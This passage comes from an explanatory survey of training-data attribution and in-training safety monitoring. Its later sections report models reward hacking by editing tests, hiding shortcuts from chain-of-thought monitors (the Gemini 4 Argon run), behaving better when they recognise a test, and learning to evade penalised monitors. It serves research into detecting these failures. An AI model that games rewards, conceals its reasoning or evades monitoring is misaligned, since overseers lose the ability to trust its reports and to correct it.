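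*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used networks that turn activations into text, and these networks named the secret word of most of the models tested. It proposes, as future work, applying the same method to snapshots of a model from before and after safety training. Nobody would know the right description of such a change in advance, so researchers would have to test each claim by experiment, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with the emoticons.

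## Can a change be traced to the training data that caused it?

Even a correct description of what changed between two checkpoints does not identify the training examples responsible. Finding them looks easier than it is, because the training software calculates each update from one batch of text, and developers who keep the order of their data can look up which batch it was. They can even recalculate the update without one of the documents in that batch.

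That document's contribution to the finished model is much harder to determine. A batch can hold tens of millions of tokens, so one document's share of an update is usually tiny. AdamW also spreads that share over time. With the usual setting of 0.9 for its first running average, about a third of a gradient's weight is still to come after ten steps. More importantly, every later update depends on the parameters that earlier ones produced, so without the document, every later batch would have had a slightly different gradient. Later training may also have undone the document's effect, or the model may have learned the same thing from other text.

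### The effect of one step on another example

Researchers usually start with a single step. Suppose the plain update rule changes the parameters $\theta$ using one training example $z$, whose loss has the gradient $g_z$. The update is $-\eta g_z$. A second example $x$ has the gradient $g_x$. Multiplying each slope in $g_x$ by the change in that parameter and adding up the results gives the approximate change in the loss on $x$:

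$$L(x;\theta-\eta g_z)-L(x;\theta)\approx g_x\cdot(-\eta g_z)=-\eta\,g_x\cdot g_z.$$

With a step size of 0.1, $g_z=(1,2)$ and $g_x=(3,-1)$, a training step on $z$ moves the two parameters by −0.1 and −0.2. The first movement lowers the loss on $x$ by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2, so the rule predicts a drop of 0.1. This drop equals the step size, 0.1, times the dot product of the gradients, $1\times3+2\times(-1)=1$. If $g_x$ were $(3,-2)$, the dot product would be −1, and training on $z$ would raise the loss on $x$ by about 0.1.

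Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this rule. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up how much the loss on $x$ changes every time training uses $z$. That would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses gradients from a set $C$ of saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,x)=\sum_{t\in C}\eta_t\,g_x(\theta_t)\cdot g_z(\theta_t).$$

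If the dot products at three checkpoints are 1, 0.5 and −0.8 and the learning rate is always 0.1, the score is $0.1+0.05-0.08=0.07$. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that if training used two copies of the same document at different times, the ideal version almost always gives them different scores, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score.

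### Allowing for the rest of training

TracIn counts the effect of each step when it happens and ignores what later steps do to it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examine a formula that includes the later steps. If training had left out $z$ at step $s$, the loss on $x$ at the final step $T$ would have been higher by about

$$\eta_s\,g_x(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]g_z(\theta_s).$$

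$H_t$ is the Hessian, a table of how much each slope changes when each parameter moves. Each factor in the product describes how one later step transforms the difference that $z$ made.

In the one-weight network from the first section, the loss has a curvature of 8. At a learning rate of 0.01, each further step multiplies any earlier difference in $w$ by $1-0.08=0.92$. The first update moved $w$ by 0.08, but skipping it would change $w$ by only about 0.001 after 50 more steps. A large network also has flat directions, where the factor is 1 and the difference persists, and directions in which the loss curves downwards and the difference grows.

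Influence functions, an older method from statistics, don't follow the individual steps. They estimate how far the minimum of the loss would move if one example counted slightly more. Per unit of extra weight on $z$, the loss on $x$ changes by

$$-\,g_x^\top H^{-1}g_z.$$

The inverse of $H$ appears because the minimum moves further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. With the earlier gradients (1, 2) and (3, −1), if the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 10 for the second, the loss on $x$ falls by $3/1-2/10=2.8$ per unit. If the curvatures are swapped, it rises by 1.7. Whether an example helps or harms therefore depends on the curvature as well as the gradients.

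For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries. The formula also needs a minimum with no flat directions, which neural networks rarely reach. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually replace $H$ with a similar matrix that has no negative curvature, add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, and treat each layer separately. A method called K-FAC then approximates each layer's part by assuming that the layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients flowing back to it. For a weight matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, K-FAC stores about 10 million numbers instead of 5.6 trillion. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used a refined version, EK-FAC, to apply influence functions to large language models.

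### Checking the predictions by retraining

The direct way to check an attribution is to remove some data and train again. Researchers usually do this for many random subsets, then calculate the rank correlation between the losses the attribution method predicted on a test example and the actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

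The approximations can do very badly on this test. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with LoRA, leaving out a random 1% of the examples each time. EK-FAC and another approximate method, TRAK, did no better than guessing, while MAGIC scored 0.97. MAGIC extends the backward pass through every update in the training run to find how the final loss depends on the weight given to each training example. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation can predict the effect of removing any subset of the examples. But the calculation must be repeated for every test example, and each one takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

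MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because it adds up the effects of the removed examples without accounting for interactions between them. If two documents state the same fact, the model may forget it only after losing both. Deleting data can also make a model memorise more of what remains, as happened with personal information in an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe.

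Long training runs cause more serious problems. In *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues applied MAGIC to small models that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, growth at that rate compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, too large for ordinary 32-bit numbers, and 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient made all the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another.

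Results were much better over short stretches of training. For four 100-step windows in a 152-million-parameter model, the median correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. On the same subsets, the dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero.

Even these accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new scores for the same blocks of text had a rank correlation of at most 0.09 with the old ones. Results for whole categories of data were more consistent. Worked examples and simple sums appeared at more than twice their normal rate among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. In a separate test, the model solved none of 200 held-out problems when it trained without the worked examples, compared with 148 when the researchers removed the same amount of random data.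 The held-out problems had the same format as the worked examples, which probably explains part of the difference.

Earlier methods introduced an avoidable error by assuming the plain update rule even for models trained with AdamW. When Deng and colleagues took AdamW's running averages into account, the correlation for GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the corrected method scored 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation less accurate. These scores are for removing one example from one step, so they are not directly comparable with MAGIC's.

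Checking attributions by retraining takes far more computation than producing them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used 190 GPU hours for attribution with EK-FAC and about 5,700 hours on faster GPUs to train the 275 models in its experiments. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) ran retraining tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 100 subsets of fairly small datasets. For pretraining, *STRIDE* (2026) used 256 subsets to test attributions for models with up to 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens. Its method took 9.9 hours on the largest model and agreed with retraining better than earlier methods did, but those methods agreed poorly, with one scoring about 0.07. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 270 times as many parameters as the largest model in *STRIDE* and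 trained on more than 900 times as many tokens.

### When an example helps and when it harms

In the TracIn example above, the third dot product was negative, so training on $z$ lowered the loss on $x$ at first and raised it later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, looked for reversals like this. They randomly sampled parameter values near a checkpoint, as researchers do for the LLC and susceptibilities, and measured whether the losses on two examples tended to rise and fall together.

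Their first model was a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants before it learned to separate mammals from birds. Training on "dog" at first helped the network with "sparrow", since both are animals, but later, when the network had to learn how the two differ, it made the network worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" showed the same reversal. The researchers also left out examples for only short periods, and this had the greatest effect when the measured influence was at its peak.

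They found similar changes in Pythia models. Very early in training, training on opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but soon each began to hinder learning the other. The influence of repeated patterns on one another began to change at about step 128, grew for roughly 30,000 steps and then declined. These measurements come from saved checkpoints, without retraining the models. In an experiment that did alter training, giving repeated patterns more weight just as induction heads began to form in a small language model sped up their formation much more than doing so earlier.

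If a training example helps early in a run and harms later, the two effects can cancel out in a single score for the whole run. A total of zero may be correct for the finished model even though the example influenced the model during training.

### Finding the document that states a fact

Someone investigating a false answer may just want to find the document it came from. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can do this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Of the other methods, EK-FAC fell from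 70% to 45%, and TracIn did poorly throughout.

The researchers attribute much of this to the loss. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, so at $p = 0.99$ it is a hundred times smaller. The model has learned the tokens that state the fact, so they contribute very little to the document's gradient compared with the rest of the text. Using the log-odds and scoring only each document's most relevant tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

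Part of the failure may come from the test, though, because a document that states a fact is not necessarily one whose removal would change the model's answer. When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one would hardly change the answer, so a low influence score for each could be correct.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of toxic text in which scoring whole documents also caused problems. Removing the 10% of documents that EK-FAC ranked as most responsible for a small model's toxicity reduced that toxicity by no more than 10%. The scores did not reliably distinguish toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised particular groups of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

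In the tests with invented functions, an ordinary formula for ranking documents by shared words did well throughout, partly because the functions had unusual names. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses only the wording, finding the longest passages in a model's output that also appear word for word in the training data. To do this quickly, it indexes every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each one. Looking up a phrase in a trillion tokens then takes about 40 comparisons, because each comparison halves the remaining list.

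OLMoTrace is a good way to find copied text, such as the test questions that leaked into Marin's training data. But it can't show that a matching document caused the output. The same phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it without any particular one of them. OLMoTrace also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code broke the matches into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

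### Subliminal learning

Training data can also teach a model something that appears nowhere in its text, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

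The dot-product rule allows for this, because training on a number sequence makes "cat" more likely whenever the two gradients point in similar enough directions, even if the texts have nothing in common. Barez and colleagues report that the effect depends on a small set of "divergence tokens", where models with different traits would choose different numbers.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA update, which sets the size of its two matrices. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the conversation opened with different instructions from those used in training. With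 no opening instructions, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 13% of its answers.

That makes number sequences an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but later work suggests that other training data can pass on traits too. *Imprinting* (2026) found that a student trained on a teacher's ordinary answers to tasks can pick up the teacher's attitude to harm along with its skills. Only about 2% of the tokens were divergence tokens, and they included common words such as "how". In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured strength of a hidden trait rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the number of training examples grew from 10,000 to 60,000. Leaving out the first divergence token in each example lowered the score from 8.5 only to 7.1, so much of the signal must have been elsewhere in the text.

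Developers who screen a batch by reading it could therefore approve every example and still get an update that changes the model in a way they don't want. The gradients depend on the model's current parameters as well as the text, so the same numbers can have no such effect on another model. Developers can measure the effect by testing the model after the update or by calculating the dot product with examples of the behaviour that worries them. Both methods require them to know which behaviour to look for, and developers who have only seen a list of random numbers would have no reason to ask the model about wolves.

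## Can developers tell during training that behaviour is going wrong?

Screening the training data can miss a harmful update, so developers also examine the model while it trains. They can test how its checkpoints behave, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or measure its activations. A warning is most useful while they can still change the data or the reward, or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

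Much of this research concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task properly. For example, a model told to write a program that passes certain tests might edit the tests instead.

### Testing checkpoints

The most direct method is to give a checkpoint a set of prompts and count the bad responses. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes such tests on Google's Gemini models, including ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that gave the model a chance to cheat. The results suggest that supervised fine-tuning is a good stage to intervene, and the researchers plan to try this.

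Tests of this kind easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, a test with 500 prompts has a 61% chance of missing it. Developers would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would have to repeat the test at every checkpoint.

A model may also behave better on a test because it recognises the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, describes a case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on the company's existing alignment tests, which looked like a great improvement, but it had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may be higher,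 because the subtraction only partly corrected for the model's awareness of the tests.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini during programming tasks. This caught far more reward hacking than examining only o3-mini's actions and outputs. It's easier to spot a written plan to cheat than to infer one from a long program.

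Monitoring a model's reasoning only works if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has better control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not exist yet.

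### The Gemini 4 Argon case

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published by Google in October 2026, gives an unusually clear example of how training can make written reasoning less informative. In one small run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run wasn't used to produce Argon or any other released model. Google's researchers analysed it afterwards to find out what such a penalty does.

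Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while characteristics of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Someone who tracked only the words would have thought that the model was learning not to cheat. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

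Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some number of attempts at the start. If shortcuts became more common at the same rate as those characteristics, it would take 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop in hacking-related words therefore greatly overstated the decline in open discussion, possibly because the model mentioned its shortcuts more briefly or in milder words.

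The metric was misleading because it measured the same reasoning text that the penalty acted on. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it, and if the shortcut is still rewarded, not writing about it earns more reward. The researchers could detect the change only because the solutions also gave them evidence that did not depend on what the model wrote about them.

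In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although one small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Baker and colleagues had already found something similar in deliberate experiments. Making the monitor's verdict part of the reward helped at first, but with enough training the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

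Training may distort a model's reasoning even when only the final output is scored. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost reward each time it used a certain word in its final output. The model writes its reasoning first, and the output depends on that reasoning. Reasoning that avoids the word makes the output more likely to avoid it too, so reinforcement learning also favours such reasoning, even though the reasoning isn't scored.

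Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the problem goes beyond written reasoning. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1 when it does, while a shortcut always earns 1 but costs 2 if a monitor detects it. If $p$ is the chance of detection, the shortcut pays better on average when

$$1 - 2p > 0.4,$$

or when $p$ is below 0.3. A monitor that catches half of all shortcuts would seem to be good enough. But if it catches one kind every time and another kind never, the first kind earns −1 and the second earns 1, so training will favour the second. The monitor then detects fewer and fewer violations, just as it would if the model were becoming honest.

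Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe in this situation, and that better monitors help but don't solve the underlying problem. Baum's analysis is about incentives, so it shows which behaviour the reward favours but not how quickly a real model would learn it. The Gemini run suggests that even a small run can move a model towards that behaviour.

### Persona vectors

A model's activations may reveal changes that it does not write about. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They studied three traits they called evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

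The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. A language model uses the description to write pairs of opposite instructions, such as one to flatter the user and one to be candid, along with questions likely to bring out the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that did not follow the instructions. They then average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract:

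$$v = \bar a_{\text{with trait}} - \bar a_{\text{without trait}}.$$

This difference is the persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it, which is evidence that the vector affects behaviour as well as reflecting it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes later work that extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions of a standard personality model, and combined them.

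To measure the effect of fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues ran the same questions through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the activations at the last token before the answer. The movement along the persona vector is

$$s = (\bar h_{\text{tuned}} - \bar h_{\text{original}})\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If the vector points along the first of two activations and the average moves from (1.2, 0.5) to (2.0, 1.1), then $s$ is 0.8. The movement of 0.6 in the second activation doesn't affect $s$.

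Researchers fine-tuned the models on data that displayed one of the traits, and also on data with flaws such as wrong medical advice or mathematical mistakes. Some of the flawed data increased traits that the examples did not display. The further a model moved along a trait's vector, the more strongly its answers tended to show that trait, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

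These correlations are high, but vectors for the wrong trait also had correlations from 0.34 to 0.86, so the method is probably detecting, in part, a general change for the worse. The correlations also come from comparing many fine-tuned models with each other. They show that the measurement can rank finished models, but not that it changes early enough within a single run for developers to prevent the damage. Developers could calculate $s$ at every checkpoint, but they would have to check that the vector still worked, because the directions that represent features can change during training.

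Persona vectors can also screen data before training. For each training prompt $x_i$, the researchers compare the answer in the data, $y_i$, with the answer the original model would have given, $y'_i$. The average difference over $N$ examples is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y'_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $a$ is the average activation over the answer. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because some prompts produce high values whatever the answer is. A large $\Delta P$ means that the data would push the model towards the trait. The researchers could use it to predict the effects of whole datasets and to pick out individual examples, some of which did not look harmful to a language model that screened the text.

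A related method can help detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. Several features that had become more active corresponded to unpleasant characters. One of them, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly, and its activity could predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour, so developers who detect the problem early could fix it with little extra training.

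Researchers have to choose a trait before they can extract a persona vector for it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this step by training two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

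The researchers had to confirm these findings with other methods, because the training requires only that the two copies can interpret each other's output, not that a description is true in the ordinary sense.

### Forecasting reward hacking

Developers would prefer to know that a training run is likely to go wrong before bad behaviour becomes common. Abahana and colleagues (2026) predicted reward hacking from training diagnostics with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.82. This means that a randomly chosen case with reward hacking gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it 82% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

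That is useful, but it would not make a reliable alarm. If 10 of 100 runs led to hacking, and the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 would also flag about 29 of the 90 harmless runs. Nearly four in five alarms would be false.

*SimHack* (2026) tries to make the forecast before reinforcement learning begins. It predicts $t_{50}$, the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts involve hacking. The starting model's hacking rate can be a misleading predictor. In one comparison, the model that hacked more at the beginning had a much later $t_{50}$. Changing the order of the tasks, the learning rate or the number of attempts also altered the course of hacking considerably, even with the same starting model. Developers would therefore have to repeat the forecast whenever they changed the training recipe.

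Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) looks for the causes of such changes in behaviour. If attempts that show a trait earn more reward on average than attempts that don't, training will tend to make the trait more common, even if nobody intended to reward it. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the different pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. This could be more useful to developers than an alarm alone, because it would help them decide what to change.

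Other warning signs come from activations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an index that flags answers whose internal representations lie far from those seen during reward model training. It also warns that any such measure becomes less reliable once training optimises against it. For example, developers who penalise long answers because length was a sign of hacking may get short answers that exploit the reward model in another way.

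### From a warning to an intervention

The K2 Team's monitor for loss spikes already combines a measurement, a threshold and an automatic response. Barez and colleagues found no published system that combines monitoring of a model's internals with thresholds and intervention at the scale of large training runs. Work from around the same time supplies only parts of such a system.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested two ways of monitoring activations during reinforcement learning, an ordinary linear probe and a method called representational effective theory. When the researchers used either monitor's readings to shape the reward, reward hacking stayed low across all three random seeds, while direct penalties were less reliable.

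The researchers also checked whether the monitors still worked at step 720, after the model had trained against them. Both monitors still flagged nearly all of the 278 responses that involved hacking and raised few false alarms on the 275 that did not. This is encouraging, since probes can go out of date as the activations drift. But the researchers used the same responses before and after training, so the check shows only that the monitors could still recognise familiar hacks. They might have missed any new kind of hack the model had invented.

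A low rate of detected hacking isn't enough to show that an intervention worked. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a run as a failure if the model exploits the loophole more often than it answers correctly. A run also fails if the share of correct answers falls below half that of the original model, because a model can satisfy a monitor by producing useless answers. The researchers then close the loophole and test the model again to measure what it has learned.

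It would make sense for developers to keep at least one monitor out of the reward. If the monitor used in the reward detects less hacking over time but the independent one does not, the model has probably learned to evade the first. The independent monitor can also become less reliable, because developers who repeatedly discard the runs it flags are selecting for models that evade it, though much more slowly than training against it would.

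### How much understanding is needed?

None of these methods requires a complete account of how the model works, and interpretability researchers disagree about how far to pursue one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team explains why it stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on specific tasks. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and to develop new ones only when those fail.

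The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with few features, but had no way to tell how much accuracy would be enough. It learned more from concrete tests. For instance, the team had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The team concedes in the post that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment, and does not argue that it should stop.

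Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey cites the growing difficulty of monitoring written reasoning, as well as incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators had to find out why the models did so, and the answer often depended on what was happening inside the model at the time.

The case for completely reverse engineering a network is that a correct description of its weights would also cover inputs nobody has tested. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program. One obstacle is that two features can have a strong connection in the weights without ever being active together. Such a connection looks important but may do nothing, or even do slight harm. The paper studies these connections in a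 one-layer transformer, so this research is still far from describing a frontier model in this way.

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will produce too little understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that requiring researchers to beat simple baselines on a metric favours methods that score well, whether or not they explain anything. Another critic, commenting on DeepMind's post, doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that these can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

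The evidence so far favours the pragmatic approach for failures that developers already know about. Google's researchers discovered the silent shortcuts by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions, without needing to know which circuits produced either, but they knew what a shortcut looked like. The pragmatic methods are much weaker against misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, and a fuller understanding of the weights would be most valuable there, if researchers can achieve it.
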